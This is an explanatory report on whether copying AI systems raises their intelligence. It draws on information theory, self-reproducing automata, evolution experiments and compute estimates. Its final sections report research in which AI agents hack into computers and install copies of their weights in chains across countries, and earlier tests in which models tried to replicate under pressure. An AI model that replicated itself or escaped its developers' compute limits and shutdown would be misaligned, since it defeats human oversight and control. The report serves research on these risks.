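# Whether AI systems gain intelligence by copying themselves

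## What copying an AI system means, and the argument that it raises intelligence

An AI system is a program plus a very large file of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has both can run the same system on many machines. A popular chatbot runs as many identical copies, each serving different users, and developers now also have copies work together on a single task. OpenAI used groups of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a command line) for its 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents through collective rewards, the group that found the proof had on the order of ten thousand members running at once.

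Nobody can duplicate a person like this, and training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. This difference is behind an old argument in AI that the ability to copy is itself a route to greater intelligence. According to this argument, a system and its copies are more capable as a group, the group builds a better system, and that system copies itself in turn. Whether this is right depends on hardware, how groups solve problems and how research works. It also depends on what "copy" and "intelligence" mean, since each word covers several different things.

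### What a copy contains

A running AI system has code, weights and working memory. The code is the program that tells the computer how to run the model. The weights are numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any input. The working memory holds what the system is currently using, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and its unfinished reasoning. In today's language models, this is a limited length of text called the context window.

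An instance is one running process with its own working memory. Every instance of a model uses the same weights, and in most current systems the weights don't change while the instances work. Anything an instance learns therefore stays in its working memory and is lost when that memory is cleared, unless the instance saves it elsewhere.

A copy is a second instance with the same code and weights, with or without the first one's working memory. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare the code to DNA and the memory state to a lifetime's experience. Digital computers can copy both perfectly, they note, whereas identical twins share only their DNA.

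A programming example shows why the working memory matters. Suppose a developer has asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to analyse an application's login code. The developer wants to keep the current method, signed tokens in a format called JWT, but also wants to know what switching to OAuth2 (a standard that lets an outside service vouch for the user) would involve. If the developer starts a second session, the new instance has everything in the weights about both methods but nothing about this application, so it has to read the files again and may interpret them differently. If the developer instead forks the running session, the fork starts with the whole history, including the files and analysis, and then continues separately. In Anthropic's developer documentation, which uses this example, the original continues with JWT, the fork explores OAuth2, and neither alters the other's history.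 Forking branches only the conversation, so if the fork edits a file on disk, any session working in the same directory sees the edit.

A fork doesn't have to reread everything, but it also inherits every earlier mistake. For reviewing finished work, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh instance, which does not carry over the assumptions and blind spots of the conversation that produced the work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) cautions that "Fresh is not the same as independent." A fresh instance still runs on the same weights.

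Both kinds count as copies no matter who starts the copying. Self-replication is the narrower case in which the system copies itself, and the new copy runs and can copy itself too.

### What copying might improve

The claim that copying raises intelligence may mean that each copy becomes smarter, that the group gets more work done, or that the group solves problems no single instance could solve. People can easily argue for one of these and mistakenly conclude that they have shown another.

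Copying an AI system doesn't change its weights, so it gives no reason to expect each copy to become smarter. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent. More instances nearly always get more done when the work can be divided. A thousand instances, for example, can translate a thousand documents in about the time one instance needs for one. The main dispute is over whether a group can solve problems that no single instance can. Genewein and colleagues think this is possible, and suggest that large organisations of digital workers might be much more intelligent collectively than any member.

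Whether a single instance can do a task depends, however, on what resources it gets. An instance that fails in an hour might succeed in a month. Researchers therefore need to specify those resources, and they usually do so in one of two ways.

An equal-time comparison sets many copies against one instance working for the same number of hours. In *Agensh* (2026), for example, agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, and the score was the share of tests that the rebuilt program passed. One agent reached 34%, a team of 128 reached 51%, and a team of 1,024 reached 55%. The largest team also had roughly a thousand times as much compute (processing power) as the single agent.

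An equal-compute comparison gives a single instance as much compute as all the copies combined. To use as much compute as 1,024 agents working for six hours, one agent running at the same rate would need 6,144 hours, or 256 days. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a choice between scaling up, which uses a fixed budget to make one agent stronger, and scaling out, which divides it among many agents.

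Whether a group of agents outperforms a single agent can depend on how they are compared. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested both on questions whose answers require chaining several facts. With the amount of reasoning text held equal, one agent matched or beat the groups, and the paper attributes many of the advantages reported for groups to uncounted extra computation. The result also depends on the size of the equal budget. *PACE* (2026) reports measurements by Tran and Kiela in which groups did better than a single agent with 100 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or piece of a word), too few for a single chain of reasoning to finish, but worse with 500 or more.

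A single agent does not always do better at equal compute either, and much depends on how the copies work together. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided a fixed budget of 100 agents into teams of various sizes and got the best results from teams larger than one agent but smaller than the full hundred. Neither comparison exists for the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI did not attempt a single-agent run. Ten thousand agents under human direction were enough to produce the proof, but the number needed is unknown.

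### Collective intelligence

Collective intelligence here means the range and difficulty of the problems a group can solve by working together. The idea comes from research on people. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, defined it as "the general ability of the group to perform a wide variety of tasks" and tried to measure it much as psychologists measure individual intelligence.

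Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, typically yields one general factor that accounts for 30–50% of the variation between people. Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave the groups puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. One factor, which they named *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in their first study and 44% in the second. In the first study, *c* predicted how well a group then played checkers against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), but the members' average intelligence did not. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes and when no one dominated the conversation. The members' intelligence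 correlated with *c* only weakly, at 0.15 across the two studies.

Other researchers have had trouble finding *c*. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) gathered 19 samples from the literature. Woolley and affiliated co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed in whole or in part. Across the studies that tested it, *c* correlated with performance on a further task at only 0.26, and about four-fifths of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews several failed replications and cites evidence that the factor appears only in tasks with a clear route to one correct answer.

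Defenders of a general factor of collective intelligence have more data. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found strong support for such a factor. The way a group collaborated predicted the factor better than its members' skill did. But Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) later found a more complex structure in a dataset of the same size. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, they report that a model with three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) beneath a general one fits better than the alternatives.

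For copies of an AI system, the limits of this research matter more than the dispute over it. The *c* factor ranks groups against each other, but it does not show that a group outperforms its best member or that a large group outperforms a small one. The people in these experiments also differed from one another in ways that instances with identical weights do not. The method does carry over. *Superminds Test* (2026), which applies the idea to societies of AI agents, follows the human research in measuring a group's intelligence through structured tasks rather than inferring it from how much its members interact.

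### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind might surpass human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it grows by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Each form is best at different tasks, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. He argues that all three have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually build the others.

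Copying leads directly to the collective form, which the guide also compares with speed. A collective needs more communication and a task that splits into parts. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. On this reasoning, a single fast mind can do anything that a comparable collective can. The obvious exception is that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, but the guide argues that one fast system could try different approaches at different times.

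Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, made the fullest early case for copying as an advantage in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). The paper sorts the possible advantages of digital minds over human minds into four groups: better hardware, the ability to improve themselves, better co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Copying falls under co-operation. Sotala cited an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost 216,000 to 252,000 dollars over 18 years, and people often start productive work even later. By contrast, copying a digital mind takes little time and requires only access to hardware, so the available hardware determines how many copies can exist. As an illustration, Sotala estimated that a mind able to hijack as many personal computers as the best malware writers of the day could run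 about 12,000 copies of itself, assuming that each copy needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and that computers had become a hundred times more powerful.

The other advantages in Sotala's co-operation group make copies more useful once they exist. Large groups of people suffer from free riding because members benefit from the common effort whether or not they contribute. Copies of one mind could share the same goals and so need no policing. They would also share concepts, which should make misunderstandings rarer, and one copy could pass a skill it had mastered to the others as a self-contained module. Sotala noted that copying requires enough hardware, and that nearly all the other non-hardware advantages require minds that are easy to modify.

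### The argument in five premises

Most steps of the argument below appear both in Sotala and in Genewein and colleagues, though neither sets them out as a numbered series.

1. People, or the system itself, can copy an AI system cheaply, together with what it has learned. The copy needs no childhood and no schooling, and a fork can start with the original's experience as well as its abilities.

2. There is hardware to run many copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends held for another decade, each instance that can run today could become more instances than there are people.

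3. Many copies together solve what one cannot. They divide a problem into parts, each part fits within one instance's working memory, and the group deals with more than any member could hold at once.

4. Copies can share what each one learns, and the group can keep it. They might pool written records, or merge the changes that learning makes to their weights, so that a discovery by one instance outlives that instance.

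5. The stronger group can improve its own design, and the gain compounds. Sotala imagined a mind that makes thousands or millions of copies, gives each a different modification, tests them at length and deletes those that did not improve. A better design then makes the next round of work more productive, which is what writers on the subject call recursive self-improvement.

Some of these premises could be true and others false. If copies can solve harder problems as a group but cannot keep what they learn, copying produces a capable team that starts each task with the same knowledge. If they can keep what they learn but cannot use it to produce better designs, the team accumulates knowledge but its members do not improve. Each premise therefore needs its own test, and this report takes them in order, starting with what a program must contain to copy itself.

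## How programs copy themselves, and where improvement comes from

The first premise is that copying an AI system takes few resources and that the copy keeps what the original learned. This is clearly true on an ordinary computer, since the operating system can duplicate any file, including a file of weights. When AI models copy themselves in researchers' tests, they do it in much the same way, by transferring files to another machine. It is less obvious how a program could copy itself without the operating system's help, or whether copying could produce something better than the original. Work on both questions goes back to the 1930s and 1940s.

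### Programs that print themselves

A program that takes no input and prints its own source code can't simply be a print command followed by the program's full text in quotation marks. The full text includes the print command and the quotation marks, so the quoted text would have to contain a quotation of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end.

The way out is to use one piece of text twice. It works even in English:

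Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out exactly the same line. Programmers call a program of this kind a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. In the language Python, a quine fits on one line:

```
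c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half defines `c`, a text template for the whole program with a gap (`%r`) where the template itself belongs. The second half fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one, so the output matches the program character for character. A programmer can add anything else to the program, such as a calculator or a game, and the program will print that too if the template includes it.

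In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now known as the recursion theorem. It applies to any procedure *Q* that a computer can carry out on two inputs, the source code of a program and some other data *y*. For every such *Q*, there is a program *p* that, given only *y*, does what *Q* would do with *p*'s source code and *y*. Any program can therefore be written to use its own source code without receiving it as input.

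The proof uses one text twice, as the quine does. Let *s*(*f*, *a*) be the two-input program *f* with its first input fixed at *a*. Let *n* be the program that takes *x* and *y* and runs *Q* on *s*(*x*, *x*) and *y*. Then *p* is *s*(*n*, *n*). Given *y*, *p* runs *n* on *n* and *y*, which means running *Q* on *s*(*n*, *n*) and *y*. Since *s*(*n*, *n*) is *p*, this runs *Q* on *p*'s own source code and *y*.

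If *Q* returns its first input, *p* is a quine. If *Q* takes source code and tries to improve it, *p* is a program that tries to improve itself. The theorem guarantees that *p* exists, but *p* is only as good at improving code as *Q* is. Self-copying also requires no intelligence. As of 2020, the shortest known nontrivial quine in JavaScript was 21 characters long.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

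In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), published after his death, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a physical machine could reproduce. The book's editor, Arthur Burks, reconstructed the relevant part from von Neumann's 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois. Von Neumann imagined a machine that floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, picks them up, and assembles them. The parts include switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut.

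It has three components. The constructor takes a description of any machine, recorded as a chain of symbols, and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes. The copier turns any description into two identical ones. The controller first has the copier duplicate the description, then has the constructor build the machine from one of the duplicates. Finally, it attaches the other duplicate to the new machine and releases them both.

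Von Neumann then supplied a description of the constructor, copier and controller themselves. From it, they produce a new constructor, copier and controller with their own description attached, which can do the same. In this version the parent gives up its description, but Burks points out that it could keep one if the copier made an extra duplicate. The reasoning is not circular, because von Neumann had defined the three components to work with any description before he chose this one.

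The constructor follows the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates its symbols without interpreting them. Von Neumann thought a chain of symbols was much easier to copy than a machine whose parts connect in every direction. Cells turned out to use DNA in a similar way, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next generation. An AI system's weights are also used in both ways. The code that runs the model applies them to each input, and a copy command treats them as a long string of digits. Copying therefore takes the same effort per digit whether the weights encode great skill or random noise.

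### Where greater complexity comes from

Von Neumann was interested in reproduction because two ideas that both seemed obvious contradicted each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it, so complexity should fall from parent to offspring. Yet living things have descended from much simpler ancestors.

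Von Neumann answered that there is a threshold: a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that number can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the number was in the millions, but said he had no good estimate. He also admitted that the idea would stay vague until someone defined complexity properly. By complexity he meant how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, though he thought the threshold would exist even if one simply counted parts. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, offers a definition based on a quantity called generation rank. It proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, and that a threshold exists.

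In von Neumann's design, offspring can surpass their parent. The parent can be given a description of the constructor, copier and controller, and of another machine, *D*, that the parent lacks. It builds all four, so its offspring can do what *D* does, which the parent cannot. But the copier did not write the description of *D*, which existed before the process began. Von Neumann said that two copies of a description are "in no sense of higher order than the thing itself".

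A random change can also alter what offspring inherit, depending on where it falls. If it hits the working parts of the constructor, copier or controller, the machine usually fails to reproduce itself fully. If it hits the section of the description that covers those components, the machine's offspring cannot reproduce. If it hits the section that covers *D*, the offspring carry a different machine, *D′*, instead and pass it on. Von Neumann suggested that real self-reproduction should include this capacity for inherited change, partly because growing crystals would otherwise qualify. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted machines that could also perform other useful tasks, and more complex ones as they evolved.

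### Why another copy adds almost no information

Information theory makes the point about copying exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. It is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the mathematicians who developed the idea in the 1960s. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program nearly as long as the digits themselves.

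Suppose that *x* is the complete code and weights of an AI system. To print two copies of *x*, it is enough to take the shortest program for *x* and add an instruction to print the result twice. So

*K*(*xx*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant that doesn't depend on *x*. For *m* copies, the program also needs to contain the number *m*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, and a few more bits to mark where the number ends. A million copies therefore add roughly 20 bits and a small overhead. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes, one copy already takes up 800 billion bits.

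Two forks of a running system can come to differ because they receive different inputs, such as when one reads a file that the other does not or gets a different result from a tool. Language models also pick each word partly at random, so forks can diverge even on the same input. Copying itself causes neither difference. Random choices add information in Kolmogorov's sense, but most of it is useless until some test separates the good outcomes from the bad ones.

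However, the argument is only about information, and a program's abilities also depend on how much computation it can do. A short program can list every proof that follows from a set of axioms. Any proof on that list contains little more information than the program and the proof's position in the list, yet reaching a particular one could take longer than the age of the universe. Many copies that divide the search may find it sooner. Copying puts more processors to work on what the original already had, which may be extremely valuable, but it doesn't give the group knowledge that the original lacked.

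### Copying with errors in Tierra

Researchers have also run populations of self-copying programs to see what evolves. The ecologist Thomas Ray described one such experiment, run on a virtual computer called Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He used a virtual computer partly so that the evolving programs could not become viruses on real machines.

Ray wrote an 80-instruction program, which he called the ancestor, that could only copy itself. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts their positions to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy to run independently. Unlike von Neumann's machine, it has no separate description of itself, and copies the same instructions that it runs. When about 375 programs had filled most of the memory, the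 system began deleting programs, with older and more error-prone ones at greater risk.

Ray deliberately made the copying unreliable. The system flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or about one copying error in every 12 to 31 replications of the ancestor. It also flipped bits elsewhere in memory and sometimes executed instructions slightly wrongly. Ray did not score the programs. The ones that left the most descendants were those that got the most copying done with the processor time and memory available.

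One of the first novelties was a parasite. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 turned the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error calculated its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copying routine. The resulting program could not reproduce by itself, but it could run a neighbour's copying routine. Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way round it. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Finally, cheaters of 27 instructions exploited this co-operation.

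Ray stated that there would have been no evolution without mutation at the start. To study competition among existing types, he set the mutation rates to zero. He also required programs to copy themselves exactly, because parasites could scramble code between programs and so create variation even without mutations. Populations of hosts and parasites then rose and fell in cycles but produced nothing new. He noted that computer viruses and worms copy themselves but do not evolve.

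Most of the novelties Ray reported were ways to copy with less computation or by exploiting other programs. Selection for copying alone did not favour wider abilities, and many successful programs were shorter than the ancestor and depended on neighbouring programs.

### Rewards and new functions in Avida

Avida, another platform for self-copying programs, has an outside test of ability. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions, averaging 0.225 mutations per replication of the original program.

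The programs could multiply their processing rate by performing any of nine logical functions on 32-bit strings. The multiplier was 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation built into the programs' language was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to move the data around. The original program could perform none of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest.

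The researchers ran each population for about 16,000 generations, counted at the original program's rate of reproduction. When they rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, although those populations tried more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When they withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations evolved EQU. No particular simpler function was essential, but the programs needed rewards for some of them to evolve EQU.

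The reward for EQU also mattered. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that first produced EQU would have been harmful without that reward, because it damaged other functions or slowed reproduction. In one population, a mutation destroyed a program's ability to perform NAND and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, which disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation. The first program to perform EQU in this population needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so. Nearly all the needed instructions that were missing from the original program had arisen in earlier ancestors of this program.

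Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. The complaint still matters to whether copying raises ability, because the experimenters chose the functions and supplied an exact test for each one. Selection could build up EQU only because these tests rewarded partial successes. Copying multiplied the successful programs, so useful changes survived and later changes could build on them. The programs' abilities increased, but the population never grew beyond 3,600 because each new program replaced another.

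### The error threshold

If errors supply the variation, more errors might seem to mean faster improvement. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that there is a limit. Suppose that the best sequence in a population produces σ times as many copies as its average competitor, and that each symbol has a probability *q* of being correct in the copy. A sequence of length *L* then copies perfectly with probability *q<sup>L</sup>*. The best sequence can hold its place only if

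σ*q<sup>L</sup>* > 1, or approximately *L* < ln σ / (1 − *q*).

Beyond a certain length, called the error threshold, mutations spoil good sequences faster than selection can replace them. With one error per thousand symbols and a sequence that reproduces twice as fast as its rivals, the limit is about 690 symbols. Reproducing ten times as fast raises it only to about 2,300, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the advantage. Halving the error rate doubles the limit. Eigen's basic model assumes a very large population and ignores the rare errors that happen to restore the best sequence. Sequences in which many changes are harmless can be longer.

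Ray saw something similar in Tierra, although he did not use Eigen's term. In two long runs, programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400 while the mutation rate stayed the same, and both populations died out soon after. Ray suggested that few programs of that length could still copy themselves faithfully and that their genomes may have "melted". Another population died abruptly after the mutation rate rose to a high level.

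Ordinary digital copying avoids the threshold by checking for errors. The sending computer calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and the receiving computer recalculates it from the file it receives. If the two numbers differ, the computers repeat the transfer. With a good 256-bit checksum, random damage has a chance of about one in 10<sup>77</sup> of going unnoticed. In effect *q* equals 1, so length is no longer limited. A system can therefore copy hundreds of billions of weights exactly, and a copy made after a thousand generations is identical to the first, so selection cannot favor one copy over another.

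Turning off the checks would be a poor way to bring variation back. Ray described ordinary machine languages as "brittle", meaning that a random change to a program almost always breaks it, and he designed Tierra's language with only 32 instructions to make useful mutations more likely. Weights are less fragile than code, so developers routinely round them to fewer digits to save memory. Even so, someone would still have to measure whether a random change to the weights made the model better. Developers instead produce variation deliberately by training new weights, and AI agents can do so by editing their own code and testing the results.

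## How many copies can run

A checksum can guarantee that a copy of an AI system is exact, but the copy can't produce even one word until a computer loads its weights into fast memory and does billions of calculations with them. The argument's second premise is that there is enough hardware to do this for many copies at once.

### Storing a copy and running one

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Its 753 billion weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Newkirk, 2026, *GLM-5.2*). They fit on a two-terabyte consumer drive, and a gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under three and a half hours. Running the model takes far more equipment, since just holding the weights requires 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut that to five chips but reduce quality somewhat.

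Instances that run on the same chips can share one set of weights, so a second instance needs memory for its own context and a share of the chips' time, but not another 19 chips. Chips process many instances together in batches, and while they have time to spare, an operator can add instances without slowing the others much. Once the chips are fully busy, every new instance takes time from the rest. If a group of chips can produce at most 10,000 tokens a second, 100 instances get 100 tokens a second each, and 200 instances get 50.

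To get more work done, the operator has to buy more chips or take them away from other uses. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run about 20 times more instances of an artificial researcher within hours if it gave them priority over its other work, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware.

### Why the hardware that trains a model can run so many copies

Training a large model uses thousands of chips for months. When training ends, the developer still has the chips, and running each copy of the model takes only a tiny fraction of them.

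A rough calculation shows why. When a language model processes one token, the computer does about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each weight it uses. Training takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight. A model that uses *N* weights and trains on *D* tokens therefore needs about 6*ND* operations for training and 2*N* for each token it processes afterwards. With the compute that went into training, the developer could process

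6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

The size of the model does not affect the estimate of how many copies can run on the chips that trained it. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could process 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. If each instance works at 35 tokens a second, the chips could run about 100,000 instances at once.

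Real numbers can differ a good deal from this. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages of training, which often have the model practise on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much compute as the first stage, or more. In those stages the model generates much of the text itself, so the developer is running many instances before training ends.

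The best-known estimate of how many copies could run is from the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI system could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

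Suppose that training a human-level system takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that a running copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is one common guess for the human brain. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so one copy uses 3.15 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a year, and the computation used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. The result depends entirely on the ratio between the two numbers, so if training took only 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the same calculation would give 320,000 copies. Karnofsky had to guess both numbers in 2022, before anyone had built such a system. The general point that many copies can run at once has held up better than the figure, since OpenAI could already assign some ten thousand agents to the Navier–Stokes problem.

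### How fast the number can grow

The number of copies an operator can run also rises over time, because chips improve, companies buy more of them, and developers find ways to get the same results with fewer calculations. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which the researchers round down to tenfold. They call the combined quantity "effective compute", since a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as extra chips. At that rate, an operator who can run 1,000 instances of a system today could run 10,000 in a year and 100 million in five years.

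The tenfold rate assumes that all three trends continue. Growth in spending is the easiest to doubt. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without it, the cost of running a fixed workload would fall at least fourfold a year. A budget that runs 1,000 instances would then run about a million after five years, a hundredth of the earlier figure but still a very large group.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and that the operator spends all the extra compute on running it. So far, developers have instead used much of the growth to train larger models, which need more compute per instance. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might need much more compute, and that AI research and simulations might take a large share of any new capacity. The hundred million would therefore be copies of today's system, and better systems would probably exist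 by then in smaller numbers. A system that found more efficient algorithms could also run more copies of itself, which matters for self-improvement.

Growth could also be faster than tenfold. Genewein and colleagues call their rate conservative and near the low end of published estimates. The prices developers charge for reaching a fixed benchmark score have fallen even faster than the fourfold drop in compute costs. One estimate cited in the paper puts the fall since 2023 at five- to tenfold a year, and another at 13-fold. Part of the fall in prices comes from competition between developers, so it overstates the drop in computing needed per task.

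The second premise doesn't depend on the exact rate. Groups of thousands of copies already run, and even at fourfold growth a year, an operator who can run 10,000 copies of a system today could run about 10 million in five years for the same money.

### When the system makes the copies

So far, operators have decided how many copies to run. A system that replicates itself takes over that decision, but it gains no intelligence by doing so. A thousand instances have the same weights whether a company starts them on its own servers or the system starts them on other people's machines, and on equal hardware they reason equally well.

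A developer can limit how much compute its AI system gets and can shut the system down, but loses both forms of control if the system can find new machines and copy itself onto them. The copies may also survive attempts to remove them.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the steps a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining money and computers, getting its weights out of the developer's control, installing them elsewhere, and staying there. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, although they could do many of the steps. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that success on its own replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The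 institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

### Palisade Research's test

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, gave an agent a single instruction to break into another computer and, in the same run, set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. The open-weight models, from the Chinese Qwen family, copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not, because their weights stay on the developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen weights instead.

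| Model | Weights copied | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
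| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The rates in the table leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so they measure ability rather than willingness. Some models refused often, including Qwen3.5-122B, which refused 77 of 124 times and succeeded in only 7% of all its runs. Success rates rose quickly, from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. But Opus 4.6 installed a copy of Qwen, a weaker model, so only the Qwen models' own runs count as self-replication.

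Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. They started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented computer in Canada, and it installed itself on one in the United States. That copy installed another in Finland, which installed a fourth in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

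A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. That takes more than three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33% and at least 17 at 6%, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

The researchers made the task easy. Each target had one simple weakness and no further defences, and the agent didn't have to search for suitable hardware. Every computer in the chain had a powerful AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few ordinary computers have. The researchers also instructed the models to replicate. Air and colleagues say they measured whether models could copy themselves, not whether they would try to unasked. On the second question, they cite earlier experiments in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. But the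 experimenters had set up that situation, and the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Palisade's copies needed expensive chips, which tend to be in monitored data centres. Anthropic looked at what could run without such chips. In one experiment, described in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about 55 dollars each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. Sotala's 2012 estimate of how many copies a mind could run also relied on other people's cheap machines.

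A second experiment used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed an AI agent on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. Small models did better when they left notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

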